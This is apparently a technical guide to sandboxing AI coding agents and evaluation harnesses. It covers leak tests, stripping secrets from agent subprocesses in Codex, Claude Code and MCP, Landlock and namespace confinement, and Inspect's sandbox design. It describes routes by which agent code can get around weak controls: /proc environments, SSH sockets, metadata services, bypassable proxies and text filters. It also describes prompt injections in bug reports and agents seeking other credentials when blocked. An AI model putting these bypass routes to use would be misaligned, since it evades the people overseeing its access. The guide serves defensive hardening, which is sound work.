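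Matching permission records do not always indicate a leak, because they also match when the sandbox and the host both give a program full administrator rights. Andronchik and Lokhmakov recorded such cases as inconclusive. One of Daytona's disk results also changed between runs, depending on which storage devices the host had connected, so a single clean result is weak evidence.

### Checking a runner's configuration

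A developer can apply the same approach to the sales.csv runner with a much shorter test. The developer first sets an environment variable called TEST_KEY in the harness, saves a file with an invented key in the home folder, and chooses a server that they control. This program then tries to reach all three:

```python
import os, socket

def attempt(name, action):
    try:
        action()
        print(name, "succeeded")
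    except Exception as error:
        print(name, "failed:", type(error).__name__)

attempt("variable", lambda: os.environ["TEST_KEY"])
attempt("home file", lambda: open("/home/ana/test_key.txt").read())
attempt("network", lambda: socket.create_connection(
    ("my-test-server", 443), timeout=5))
```

The developer should first run the program outside the sandbox, in a terminal where TEST_KEY is set, to confirm that all three attempts succeed. In the sales.csv runner, reading the variable should fail with a `KeyError`, because the runner passes on only PATH, but the other two attempts should still succeed. In a container without the home folder, opening the file should fail with a `FileNotFoundError`. The program prints the type of error so that the developer doesn't mistake a typo for protection. The developer should also try the network connection with the server's numeric address, because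 a failed name lookup doesn't prove that the sandbox blocks connections.

It helps to write down the expected result of each test beforehand, because it is easy to look at a long list of readable folders afterwards and decide that they are probably fine. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing agent benchmarks, has a short list of rules that can serve as a starting point. It advises against running the agent as administrator inside the container or giving it the Docker socket, through which a program can control Docker on the host. It also recommends making host folders read-only wherever possible.

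The tests have to run the same way as the model's code. gVisor's quick trial command, for instance, gives a program read access to the host's entire file system by default, whereas a normal container exposes only the folders in its configuration. A test run with the trial command would report a problem that the real runner may not have. Printing the kernel's log confirms whether gVisor is running, because gVisor shows joke messages there instead of the host's log.

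When an agent has several tools, developers need to run the tests through each one. In experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, *Ring-0 by Default* found that access checks applied to individual tools rather than to the whole process. A write that the file tool blocked could still go through the shell, so a developer who tested only the file tool would wrongly conclude that the file was safe. The limit should therefore apply to every process that the agent starts.

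Teams should test network rules by attempting real connections, even if the configuration looks right. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* warns that a policy has no effect unless the cluster has a network component that implements it, and that pods may make any outgoing connection by default. SandboxEval's communication tests target outside services, so a team with a setup like Dyff's should also try to reach internal addresses, including the few that the policy permits.

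SandboxEval also examines one run at a time, with no test for a background process that survives the timeout or a file that is still there in the next run. Rabin and colleagues cite earlier research on the sandbox in OpenAI's GPT system, where one session could open files uploaded in another. A developer can check for leftover files by writing a marker file in one run and looking for it in the next, and for surviving processes by starting a harmless one and checking that it is gone when the tool call ends.

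During real use, transcripts can reveal attempts that the tests didn't foresee. In the evaluation of research agents described in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers check every transcript for network use, searches of the whole file system and paths outside the sandbox. This matters because the project files contain the answers. Such checks find problems only after the run, and a transcript of commands doesn't record every file a program opens, so they work best in addition to enforced limits.

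These tests do not detect known bugs in the sandbox software. In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that E2B's default for self-hosted installations had used the same Firecracker build for 399 days and lacked a fix for a serious vulnerability. Yet E2B was one of the two products that revealed nothing about the host. A developer should therefore record the sandbox software's version with each set of results, compare it with the latest security fixes, and repeat the tests after every update.

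## Coding agents that remove secrets from the environment of their subprocesses

SandboxEval's test programs could read every environment variable in Dyff's container, despite gVisor and a strict network policy. Such access is riskier with coding agents, because a harness usually needs at least one secret, the key it sends with each request to the model. Developers also tend to start the harness from a terminal that holds a repository token, cloud account keys or a database password.

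Many of these secrets reach the harness by accident. A developer adds them to a shell profile, a file of commands the shell runs when it starts, so that other tools can log in automatically. Every program started from that shell, including the harness, inherits them, and each command the harness runs inherits them too by default. According to Bernstein's *Environment variable isolation*, part of the documentation for a program that coordinates several coding agents, a secret can then enter the model's context through a tool's output, leave over the network, or end up in a log or a commit message.

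### Three policies and six variables

Suppose a small program reads a database to produce the figures in sales.csv, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix one of the program's tests. The developer's terminal has the six environment variables in the table below. A harness can let the agent's commands inherit all of them, remove those whose names match certain patterns, or pass only those on an allowlist. In this example, the pattern filter removes variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, and the allowlist consists of HOME, LOGNAME, PATH, SHELL, TERM and USER.

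| Variable | Contents | Inherit everything | Pattern filter | Allowlist | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `PATH` | Folders to search for programs | kept | kept | kept | Nearly every command |
| `OPENAI_API_KEY` | The harness's key for the model | kept | removed | removed | Nothing, unless the project itself calls a model |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | A token for the code repository | kept | removed | removed | GitHub's command-line tool, unless it has a stored login |
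| `DATABASE_URL` | The database's address, user name and password | kept | kept | removed | Tests that use the database |
| `HTTPS_PROXY` | The address of the company's web proxy | kept | kept | removed | Package downloads inside the company's network |
| `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` | The location of a helper that logs in to other machines | kept | kept | removed | Sending code to the repository over SSH |

The pattern filter lets the database password through because the password is in the value of `DATABASE_URL` (such as `postgres://sales_app:password@db.internal/sales`), and that variable's name contains none of the three words. Vaughan (2026), in *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot*, points out that connection strings need their own exclusions and suggests 13 more patterns, including `DATABASE_URL`. These patterns would still miss the same string in a variable called `SALES_DB`. The filter also removes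 harmless variables, such as `TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM`, which controls how a text-processing library uses the processor.

An allowlist is a better default than a pattern filter, even though it takes more work to set up. If an allowlist omits a variable that a tool needs, the tool fails and someone notices, whereas a pattern filter that misses the name of a secret exposes it while everything continues to work.

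According to *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026), tools that need `GITHUB_TOKEN` or `SENTRY_API_TOKEN` report only that authentication failed, not that the harness removed the token. A model that reads this error may look for another credential to finish its task. It would help if the harness told the model the names of the variables it withheld, but not their values.

The right length for an allowlist depends on the work. Bernstein's has 35 variable names that apply to every agent, including those for the locations of Python and Node.js installations and for the name and email address that Git records with each change. It includes `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`, so the agent in the example could still send code over SSH. But package downloads would fail behind the company's proxy until someone edited Bernstein's source code to add `HTTPS_PROXY`. Bernstein has no setting to turn the filter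 off, on the grounds that turning it off by accident would do more harm than the convenience is worth.

### OpenAI Codex

Codex supports all three policies through the `shell_environment_policy` block of its settings file. With `inherit`, the developer chooses whether to start from the full environment (`all`), a trimmed set (`core`) or nothing (`none`). Codex can then apply its built-in KEY, SECRET and TOKEN filter, remove variables that match other patterns the developer lists, add variables with fixed values, and keep only the names on an allowlist. Codex ignores an empty allowlist, so every remaining variable gets through.

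The documented default for the built-in filter changed during 2026. In June, OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* described the filter as on by default. By September, the Chinese edition of the same file, *示例配置*, described it as off. Both give `all` as the default for `inherit`, so under the September defaults all six variables in the table reach every command.

The filter's setting, `ignore_default_excludes`, is easy to misread because `true` turns the filter off. The September file also contains the line `ignore_default_excludes = false`, so a developer who copies the file gets the filter, even though it is off when the setting is left out.

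OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* recommends starting from `none` or `core`, which is stricter than the default. The default is probably a concession to convenience, since many projects need variables that no general allowlist could anticipate. For the sales program, a stricter configuration might look like this:

```toml
allow_login_shell = false

[shell_environment_policy]
inherit = "core"
ignore_default_excludes = false
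set = { DATABASE_URL = "sqlite:///test.db" }
```

If the program can use either database, the last line lets the tests run without a password by giving them a small database in a local file instead of the real one. Vaughan's two guides disagree about which variables `core` contains, so the developer should print the names of the variables the subprocess receives.

Adding an allowlist to this configuration could remove the new `DATABASE_URL`. In June, OpenAI documented that values under `set` always take precedence, but according to the September file, an allowlist can still remove them. A developer who uses both should therefore also put every name from `set` on the allowlist.

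The first line of the configuration, `allow_login_shell = false`, makes Codex reject a command's request for a login shell, which it allows by default. A login shell runs the user's profile files before the command. If those files contain the `export` lines that set the secrets, the shell sets them again, even though the policy removed them from the inherited environment.

Codex also takes a snapshot of the shell environment to speed up repeated commands, a feature that OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists as on by default. According to the subtitle of Vaughan's guide, this stores API keys on disk in plain text. Such a file would undo much of the benefit of removing secrets from the environment. Developers can turn the feature off or hide Codex's state folder from the commands Codex runs.

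### Claude Code

Claude Code removes credentials from the environment of its subprocesses only if the user sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` to 1. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, it then removes Anthropic and cloud provider credentials, any other variable it recognises as a credential, and credentials inside package registry addresses. Removing this last kind takes more than matching variable names, because a registry address, like a database address, can contain a password.

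The setting covers shell commands, hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session) and local tool servers, which the next part describes. The main Claude Code process keeps its credentials because it needs them to call the model. On Linux, the setting also limits which running processes shell commands can see, so they cannot read the environments of other processes. This also prevents shell commands from listing or stopping those processes. For example, the agent could not restart a stuck web server in another terminal, so the developer would have to do it.

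Anthropic turns the scrubbing on automatically in one case, when its GitHub integration, `claude-code-action`, is configured to accept requests from people without write access to the repository. These are the people most likely to send a prompt injection. Developers who run the agent on their own machines have to turn the scrubbing on themselves, though web pages and bug reports expose the agent to the same risk.

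Anthropic's entry does not define "recognised credential", so `DATABASE_URL` may not count as one. A team can set the variable to an empty string in the `env` block of Claude Code's settings file. Values in this block replace those from the shell, and subprocesses inherit them, but the block cannot remove a variable entirely.

### Tool servers and the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools. The tools often run in a local server, which the application starts as a subprocess. A server for GitHub needs a GitHub token but not a database password.

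According to Model Context Protocol's *stdio*, the protocol's Python library by default copies only an allowlist of variables from the application's environment, then adds whatever the developer supplies for that server. It also skips any variable whose value starts with `()`, the old format for storing a shell function, because some older shells could run code hidden in such values. The TypeScript version, reproduced on Glama's *Codebase MCP*, lists the six names in the table's allowlist. The list is modelled on `sudo`, a standard program for running commands as another user.

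Codex similarly has a separate list of the variables to forward to each tool server. These lists suit tool servers well because the variables a server needs are usually known in advance, whereas the commands a coding agent will run are much harder to predict.

The library keeps HOME in the environment. Removing it would not protect the credential files in the home folder, since a program can look up the folder's location from the user's ID. Setting HOME to an empty folder, as one of Vaughan's example configurations does, prevents accidental use of stored logins but does not stop a program from deliberately searching for them.

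### Apache Magpie's clean-environment launcher

Claude Code and Codex remove environment variables when the harness starts a command, while Apache Magpie, an open-source framework for agents that help to run software projects, removes them before the harness itself starts. Its launcher, described in *tools/agent-isolation/*, uses `env -i` to clear the inherited environment and gives the harness only a short list of variables. The harness never receives the cloud keys or the database password, so a mistake in its own filtering can't pass them on to commands.

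The harness still has to log in to the model. It can use a stored login, or the developer can let a variable through by naming it in `AGENT_ISO_ALLOW`. Magpie's documentation describes the second option as an explicit exception to the stripping, since the harness and possibly its commands can read whatever the developer lets through.

Bernstein also filters before the harness starts, but it passes each harness its model key as an environment variable. Every command the agent runs inherits that key unless the harness removes it. The two approaches therefore complement each other, since the first filter removes everything the harness doesn't need and the harness can then keep its model key from the commands it runs.

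Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* includes a list of what the project defends against. The list covers the whole setup, in which the launcher is one of four layers, together with a file system sandbox, rules for the agent's own tools, and confirmation prompts for actions that other people will see. Magpie claims protection against three failures:

- An agent reads a stored login that nobody asked it to use, perhaps to save the user a step.
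- A bug report contains a request to paste in the cloud credential file, and the agent complies.
- A command inherits keys that the user's shell profile had exported.

The launcher deals only with inherited keys. Preventing an agent from opening a credential file depends on the sandbox and the tool rules.

Magpie also lists what it doesn't defend against. An attacker who knows that the project contains a secret can still direct the agent to it. Data can leave through a permitted network service that also relays traffic elsewhere. Magpie also doesn't protect against a malicious MCP server in the user's personal settings, because Claude Code loads those servers and their tokens into every project. The project recommends reviewing those settings every quarter and removing unused servers.

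The launcher deliberately passes `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` through because developers need it to push code to a repository. With Claude Code and OpenCode, Magpie adds a check before the coding agent can push. Other harnesses, such as Codex or Aider, get access to the SSH agent without this check, and Magpie warns that they need their own.

### Credentials that remain within reach

A cloud command may still work after an agent removes secrets from the subprocess's environment, because cloud tools usually look for credentials in several places in turn. If the environment variables are missing, Amazon's tools check files in the home folder and eventually a service that the cloud provider runs for local programs.

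Credential files are the most common of these. Besides the cloud credential file, the home folder may hold a login for GitHub and one for the harness itself. Codex stores its login in a file by default but can use the operating system's keyring, an encrypted password store, instead. A harness can protect the other credential files by hiding their paths from commands. Magpie's Linux sandbox does this with a kernel-enforced view of the file system that omits the home folder's credentials.

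A sandbox for commands may not cover the harness's own file tools, though. According to Apache Magpie, Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. A secure setup therefore needs both the sandbox and separate rules that stop these tools from opening the credential file.

A command with a clean environment could still find secrets in the user's other processes. On Linux, a process's files in /proc include the environment it started with, and other processes of the same user can normally read it. The command could therefore read the model key from the harness's files. Deleting the variable inside the running harness does not reliably help, because the file reflects the starting values. Some Linux distributions restrict access to another process's memory more tightly but leave its environment readable. On Linux, Claude Code gives shell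 commands a separate process view, which prevents them from reading the harness's environment this way, but Anthropic's entry does not mention the same protection for hooks and tool servers. With Magpie's launcher, the harness holds fewer secrets that could be exposed, but the user's other programs may still hold some.

Login helpers hold a credential and use it on request. For example, the SSH agent behind `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` signs login requests for other machines without revealing the private key. A command that can reach the SSH agent cannot copy the key, but it can log in as the user for as long as the connection lasts. Removing the variable removes only the address of the socket through which programs reach the helper, so the sandbox should also block the socket itself. If the coding agent needs SSH, a hardware key that the user has to touch for each login keeps a person involved. Magpie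 includes a window that shows which command is waiting for the touch. Without it, the user might approve the wrong command.

On a rented cloud machine, the provider often runs a metadata service that gives temporary credentials to programs on the machine. The service typically doesn't distinguish between programs, so a subprocess can still get these credentials after secrets are removed from its environment. Network rules need to block access to the service. Codex's optional network proxy blocks connections to the local machine and to private addresses by default. Metadata services typically use an address in a separate range, called link-local, so a team should check that its rules cover it. The team can also limit the machine's permissions to what the agent needs, or give it none.

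Running the agent under a separate user account solves several of these problems, because the kernel's user ID checks keep the agent out of the developer's private files, processes and login helpers. The developer has to share the project folder between the two accounts and may have to reinstall some tools. A separate account doesn't help with secrets in the project folder or with the metadata service, which doesn't check user IDs.

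Those project secrets are hard to protect because the agent is supposed to read the project. Many projects keep passwords in a `.env` file, which the program loads when it starts. A harness can remove `DATABASE_URL` from the environment and then run a test that loads it back from this file. Anthropic has documented rules that hide `.env`, variants such as `.env.local`, and a folder of secrets from Claude Code, and OpenAI gives a similar rule for Codex. Anthropic describes the matching files as completely invisible to Claude Code. But according to Magpie, such a rule stops only the file-reading tool, so the sandbox has to block shell commands from reading the files separately.

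Hiding the file may also break the tests that load it. The best solution is to keep real secrets out of the project and give the tests invented values, as in the SQLite configuration above. If a real password was ever committed, the owner has to change it, because Git keeps earlier versions of the files even after the password is deleted from the current ones.

Developers can test these measures with fake secrets, as with the sales.csv runner. The test in Bernstein's documentation has the agent write its whole environment to a file, which also saves its real model key. Recording only the variables' names is safer. Bernstein also has an automated test that checks that each part of the program that starts an agent uses the filter. That test is worth copying because earlier versions of some parts passed on the full environment.

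### Short-lived tokens and brokers

Sometimes the agent needs a real credential. If it has to read one private repository, the developer can issue a token that can only read that repository and expires after an hour. A stolen copy would work until then, but it couldn't change the code or open other repositories. The `GITHUB_TOKEN` in the table might instead give months of access to everything the developer can reach.

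Codex can obtain short-lived tokens for its own model requests. The developer specifies a command that prints a token, and Codex reruns it every five minutes by default. A token may last longer than that, depending on the service that issues it. A short lifetime limits how long a token is useful, but the model's commands run under the same account as Codex, so they could run the token command and obtain a token unless the sandbox blocks that command or the service behind it.

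According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex makes configured secrets available while it installs a project's dependencies and removes them before the agent starts. This works for credentials that are needed only during installation. If a setup script copies a password into a configuration file, that copy presumably remains, so the script should delete it.

A broker is a program outside the sandbox that keeps the credential out of the agent's environment. It receives each request without a credential, checks it, adds the credential and sends it on. Claude Code supports this for the model key. A company can send Claude Code's requests through a gateway that adds the credential, and Anthropic documents settings that make Claude Code skip its own authentication in this case. The developer's machine then holds no key that works directly with the model provider,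 although the gateway needs some way to recognise legitimate users.

The harness must ensure that its requests go to the right gateway, or a hostile project could redirect them and collect the credentials. OpenAI explains that Codex therefore ignores settings in a project's own files that would change the model provider's address or login. Vaughan reports that in December 2025 the security company Check Point disclosed a flaw, since fixed by OpenAI, that let a downloaded project replace Codex's configuration.

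In the sales example, the agent could use a broker instead of holding the database password and the repository token. The agent would request sales figures from the broker, which would run only read-only queries on the sales tables. To publish the corrected test, the agent would have the broker propose a change to one repository. An MCP server can act as the broker, since it holds the token and offers the model a fixed set of operations, but it must run where the agent's commands cannot read its files or memory. OpenAI lets Codex users restrict which of a server's tools the model may call.

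A broker protects the credential from theft, but the agent can still misuse the credential through the broker if the broker's checks are too loose. Magpie runs GitHub's command-line tool outside the sandbox, so the agent's other commands can't read the tool's token. But the tool can still publish data to GitHub, and the sandbox's network rules don't apply to it. Magpie therefore relies on a person to confirm each action that changes something, which is a weak check if users approve as readily as those Anthropic observed. A broker that accepts only a few narrow operations needs less human attention, because the developer decides in advance what the agent can do with the credential.

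## A command-line agent confined by the Linux kernel

A subprocess with no secrets in its environment can still read the credential file in the home folder. On Linux, a program can have the kernel block that access before running the model's command. This doesn't require a container, a second user account or administrator rights.

*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, a May 2026 paper, specifies a sandbox of this kind. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, is trained to use shell commands for tasks such as editing files or collecting values scattered across a folder. The model attempts each task several times, running up to six commands per attempt, all in the sandbox.

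### The four guarantees

The specification uses P for the command's process and all of its descendants, W for the task's working directory, P_ro for a fixed list of read-only system paths, and T for the time limit. It makes four guarantees:

- **writes(P) ⊆ W**: the processes can create, change and delete files only in the working directory.
- **reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ P_ro**: they can read files only in the working directory and the listed system paths, which have to include the shell and the other programs the task needs.
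- **net(P) = ∅**: they cannot use the network.
- **wall(P) ≤ T**: they all stop within T seconds of elapsed time, which is ten seconds in the paper's experiments.

The restrictions must cover the shell's descendants because a shell command usually works by starting other programs. The sandbox therefore applies them before the shell starts. A launcher creates a child process without network access. The child gives up the ability to gain privileges, installs the file rules, moves to W and then starts the shell with the model's command. The parent process stays outside the sandbox to collect the output and enforce the time limit.

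### Landlock rules for files

Landlock, a security feature of the Linux kernel, enforces the first two guarantees. A file rule names a folder and the actions that a process may perform on everything below it (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). The sandbox permits reading files, listing folders and running programs in P_ro. In W, it also permits writing, creating and removing files. The kernel refuses these actions everywhere else, even if the program uses an absolute path. Landlock can only take access away, so the usual permission checks still apply.

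Every process the child starts inherits the rules. A process can add stricter rules but can't remove existing ones. HumanEval's guard, by contrast, only changes names inside one Python interpreter. The ban on gaining privileges covers programs such as `sudo`, which normally run with their owner's permissions instead of the user's. Linux requires this ban before an ordinary user can apply Landlock rules.

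Landlock restricts only the kinds of action that the developer lists, so that existing programs keep working when a new kernel adds more. This makes it easy to leave one out. For example, Landlock treats truncation, which shortens or empties a file, as a separate kind of action, and the paper's specification doesn't list it. If the code follows the specification exactly, a command could empty one of the user's files outside W, which would violate the first guarantee. Adding truncation to the list prevents this on kernels with version 3 or later of Landlock's interface.

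Salaün's sample code removes any restriction that the running kernel doesn't support. If Landlock is missing entirely, the code prints a message and continues without it. That is reasonable when a trusted program uses Landlock as extra protection against its own bugs, but a harness for model-written code should refuse to run the command. Bazel's automatic fallback to a weaker sandbox also risks running code with less protection than intended.

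Choosing P_ro also takes some care. Suppose the user in the sales.csv example installed Python in the home folder. Adding the whole home folder to P_ro would be the easiest fix, but it would make the credential file readable again. Within one set of rules, Landlock allows access if any rule along the path grants it, so the developer can't permit the home folder but exclude one file. Salaün recommends granting access to the most specific folders possible, which here means only the Python installation.

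Taken literally, the first guarantee would also break many ordinary scripts. They often discard output by writing it to `/dev/null`, which is outside W, and store scratch files in `/tmp`. A developer can safely allow writes to `/dev/null` and direct scratch files to a folder inside W.

### The network namespace and the watchdog

The launcher enforces the third guarantee with a new network namespace, which gives the processes their own set of network devices. A new namespace has no route to the outside, so attempts to contact a server fail. Landlock also has network rules, but they work by port number and can't distinguish between servers on the same port. A namespace is simpler when the task needs no network.

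Creating a network namespace normally requires administrator rights. The launcher avoids this by also creating a user namespace, in which an ordinary user can hold administrator rights that apply only to the new namespaces. But programs can then reach parts of the kernel that are normally open only to administrators, and a bug there might let them escape the sandbox. Since version 12, Landlock can prevent sandboxed programs from using these rights and from creating more namespaces. Salaün advises restricting both, because restricting only one leaves more of the kernel exposed.

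A network namespace also doesn't stop programs on the same machine from communicating through Unix sockets that have a path in the file system, such as the SSH agent's socket in the previous section. Since version 9, Landlock has had a separate right for connecting to these sockets, and the sandbox should withhold it for sockets outside W. The paper's specification doesn't mention this right.

The fourth guarantee depends on the watchdog, an ordinary program in the parent process that kills the command's whole session when time runs out. A program that has left the session would survive, as with HumanEval, so a Linux control group would make the guarantee more reliable.

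The watchdog also has to keep running. A model might carelessly run a command that stops every Python process on the machine, including the watchdog if it is written in Python. Landlock can prevent this from version 6 onward by limiting signals to processes inside the sandbox.

### The sales.csv example in both designs

Suppose the harness copies sales.csv into W and lists only the system's program folders in P_ro. The table compares the generic runner from the first section with a sandbox that enforces all four guarantees, including the missing truncation rule.

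| What the model's code tries to do | Generic runner | Kernel-enforced sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Read the copy of sales.csv | succeeds | succeeds |
| Overwrite the original sales.csv | succeeds | Landlock blocks it |
| Read the cloud credential file | succeeds | Landlock blocks it |
| Send data to an outside server | succeeds | fails because there is no network |
| Run for an hour | Python kills the child after 30 seconds, but its helpers may continue | the watchdog kills the session after 10 seconds |

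The runner does not enforce the first three guarantees, because its temporary directory only determines where the code starts. It only approximates the fourth, because its timeout applies to the child process but not to that process's descendants.

However, the runner strips the environment, which the four guarantees don't cover. A command in the sandbox inherits whatever variables the launcher passes on, including any keys, so a harness should both strip the environment and use the sandbox. The sandbox starts a login shell, which could set secrets again by running the user's profile files, as described for Codex. Here the shell can read those files only if the home folder is in P_ro, but it may still run a system-wide profile.

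A developer can check the sandbox with the fake-key program from the SandboxEval section. Opening the file in the home folder should now fail with a `PermissionError`, not the `FileNotFoundError` raised in a container, because Landlock leaves the file in place but blocks the program from opening it.

### What seccomp adds

Other sandboxes also use seccomp, a kernel feature that filters system calls. Before the kernel carries out a call, it runs a small filter program that can allow the call, return an error or kill the process. If the filter lets a process start child processes, they inherit the filter.

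The main benefit of a seccomp filter is that a program can reach less of the kernel. Linux has many system calls that a typical program never uses, and any of them may contain a bug. A script that adds up sales figures doesn't need to load kernel modules or change the system clock, so a filter can block these calls. The paper's sandbox doesn't include seccomp, but adding it would be useful, particularly since user namespaces expose more of the kernel.

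According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox". A seccomp filter receives the system call's number and direct arguments. When a program opens a file, it passes the memory address of the path, and the filter can't read the path stored there. The filter can therefore block all new network connections, but it can't distinguish sales.csv from the credential file. This limitation is deliberate, because the program could otherwise change the path after the filter checked it and before the kernel opened the file.

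Codex combines several of these features on Linux. According to comments in its source code, quoted on harness-architecture.pages.dev, Codex restricts file access with bubblewrap, a small program that uses namespaces to give a command a limited view of the file system. It blocks network access with seccomp and keeps its Landlock code as a backup.

### Checking the text of a command

The paper's sandbox also checks the text of each command before running it and rejects commands with patterns that indicate recursive deletion or a fork bomb. Many harnesses use such checks as their main protection because they are easy to write and they work on any operating system.

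These checks are unreliable because a command's text often doesn't show what the command will do. Suppose the model writes a script called `tidy.py` that deletes old files, then runs `python3 tidy.py`. The command looks harmless, but what it deletes depends on the script's code and the files it finds. `make test` runs whatever commands the project's build file contains. The checks also reject harmless commands, such as a search for the phrase `rm -rf` in a project's documentation.

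A harness could read `tidy.py` before running it, but the script may start other programs or download instructions. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that an application can inspect a tool call and its arguments, but cannot see or control a subprocess once it has started. Attackers exploit this by using an approved tool to run a forbidden one. The kernel can check file access without predicting what a script will do, because every program has to request access when it opens a file, however the program was started. If `tidy.py` starts a shell that starts a third program, Landlock still checks the deletion.

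NVIDIA considers blocking individual commands largely redundant when the operating system enforces limits, though possibly useful as a backup if someone misconfigures the sandbox. The text filter matters slightly more in the paper's sandbox because the four guarantees permit both things the filter looks for: deleting everything in W and starting as many processes as the machine allows. Even if the filter missed such a command, W could be restored from a copy, and a control group could cap the number of processes.

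### Limits that a program can ignore

A text filter and a Landlock rule may both be meant to prevent a deletion, but only the Landlock rule still applies if the program deletes the file another way. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by the developer georgebuilds, rates the strength of such protections on a five-level scale. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, dates the taxonomy to March 2026. The examples below mostly come from the project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*.

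| Level | Who or what enforces the limit | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing | A temporary directory with no file restrictions |
| 1, cooperative | The program itself, which can ignore or get around the limit | A proxy address in an environment variable, a list of forbidden commands |
| 2, software-enforced | Software outside the program's control, which the operator can reconfigure | A time limit, environment stripping |
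| 3, kernel-enforced | The kernel, with no way to loosen the limit once it applies | Landlock, seccomp |
| 4, structural | Nothing has to, because the protected resource isn't there | A virtual machine with its own disk, a sandbox with no network device |

The most important difference is between levels 1 and 2. The `HTTPS_PROXY` variable from the previous section, which directs web traffic through the company's proxy, is at level 1. Most programs follow it, but one that opens its own connection bypasses the proxy. The setting is useful for guiding well-behaved programs, but it doesn't stop one whose task requires another route. HumanEval's disabled functions also seem to belong at level 1, since the program could reach the same system calls in other ways.

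The taxonomy scores seven areas separately, including files, network access and credentials, because strength in one doesn't carry over to another. E2B scores 4 for isolation because it uses microVMs, but 1 for credentials because it passes secrets as environment variables that the agent can read. georgebuilds says the common combination of a strong virtual machine, an open network and exposed credentials gives a false sense of security.

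In the paper's sandbox, the file limits reach level 3 and the time limit reaches level 2. The network limit is harder to place, but level 3 seems better than level 4. Under the scoring guide, a sandbox with no network device is at level 4, except that a limit can't be stronger than the isolation it depends on. Here, a program that escaped through a kernel bug could use the host's network.

A high score doesn't mean the policy is sensible. If the developer adds the whole home folder to P_ro, Landlock will enforce that rule at level 3 and let the model's code read the credential file. georgebuilds describes the taxonomy as a first version awaiting community review, and TechRadar notes that nearly all the product scores rely on documentation instead of tests.

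### What the kernel rules leave open

The model's code can still read everything in P_ro. System folders may contain secrets as well as programs, such as a database password in a configuration file that every user on the machine can read. The developer should run the folder-listing tests from SandboxEval inside the finished sandbox and remove from P_ro any path that the task doesn't need.

Anything the code prints goes back to the model, so a secret the code can read may leave the sandbox in the output, even without network access.

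Files in W also remain after the command ends unless the harness removes them, and another program may run them later outside the sandbox. This matters little when W is a disposable folder holding a copy of sales.csv, but more when W is a developer's project, which may contain settings files that make the coding agent run certain commands automatically. NVIDIA therefore considers it mandatory to prevent the agent from changing these files, even inside the project. It also considers it mandatory to block network access and writes outside the project, but only recommends blocking reads outside the project. The paper's sandbox is stricter than NVIDIA's minimum on reads.

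The four guarantees don't limit memory or disk space, so the sandbox also needs the caps described in the HumanEval section.

Finally, the sandbox shares the host's kernel, as containers do, so a serious kernel bug could defeat Landlock, the namespaces and the file permissions at once. NVIDIA recommends running agents in a virtual machine, and ranks gVisor between a virtual machine and a fully shared kernel. It says the extra overhead is often modest compared with the model's response time. Inside a virtual machine, the kernel rules can still keep the model's commands away from the harness's files and credentials.

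## Inspect: separating the evaluation program from the machine that runs the commands

A harness can also stay outside the container or virtual machine and send commands into it. Inspect, an open-source framework for testing language models, works this way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, develops it with Meridian Labs, founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire.

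Many evaluations depend on this design. UK AISI released Inspect in May 2024, and more than 200 ready-made evaluations are now available for it, according to *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, partly because of Inspect's sandboxes. METR, another evaluation organisation, built its testing platform on Inspect.

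An Inspect evaluation consists of samples, each usually with a question and a correct answer. For each sample, Inspect sends the question to the model, carries out the model's tool calls and passes the result to a scorer, which is code that judges it. Inspect, the tools' code and the scorer run in an ordinary Python process, called the evaluation process below. Unlike HumanEval, Inspect separates this process from the sandbox, which runs only the commands that the process sends to it.

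### One call to list_files

This tool, adapted from an example in UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, lets a model see which files a folder contains:

```python
@tool
def list_files():
    async def execute(folder: str):
        """List what a folder contains.

        Args:
            folder: The folder to list
        """
        answer = await sandbox().exec(["ls", folder])
        if not answer.success:
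            raise ToolError(answer.stderr)
        return answer.stdout
    return execute
```

In AISI's example, the model has to say whether the current directory contains a file called `bar.txt`. Before the model sees the question, Inspect creates a Docker container for the sample and writes `bar.txt` into it. The call then goes through these steps:

1. The model asks for `list_files` with the folder `.`, which means the current directory.
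2. Inspect runs `execute` in the evaluation process, on the researcher's machine. So far, the folder is only a piece of text.
3. `sandbox()` finds the container that belongs to this sample, and `exec` has Docker run `ls .` there.
4. `ls` looks up `.` in the container's file system and prints `bar.txt`.
5. Docker passes the printed text back to the evaluation process, and Inspect sends it to the model.

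Only step 4 runs in the container. If the tool call specifies `/home/ana` instead, `ls` fails because the researcher's home folder isn't in the container. `execute` then raises a `ToolError`, which Inspect returns to the model so that it can try something else. If Docker itself stops responding properly, Inspect normally ends the sample with an error instead of returning the error to the model.

### A custom tool that bypasses the sandbox

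A developer could easily replace the `exec` line with `os.listdir(folder)`, Python's usual way of listing a folder. The tool would then list folders on the researcher's machine. If the task specified `sandbox="docker"`, Inspect would still create the container, but the tool would not use it. A file-reading tool with the same mistake would return the cloud credential file if the model passed it that file's path.

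Testing may not reveal the mistake. It would in AISI's example, because `bar.txt` exists only in the container and the model would answer "No". But suppose the developer keeps a copy of `bar.txt` next to the evaluation's code, has Inspect copy it into the container and starts the evaluation from that folder. Both versions of the tool would then find the file, and the sample would pass with both.

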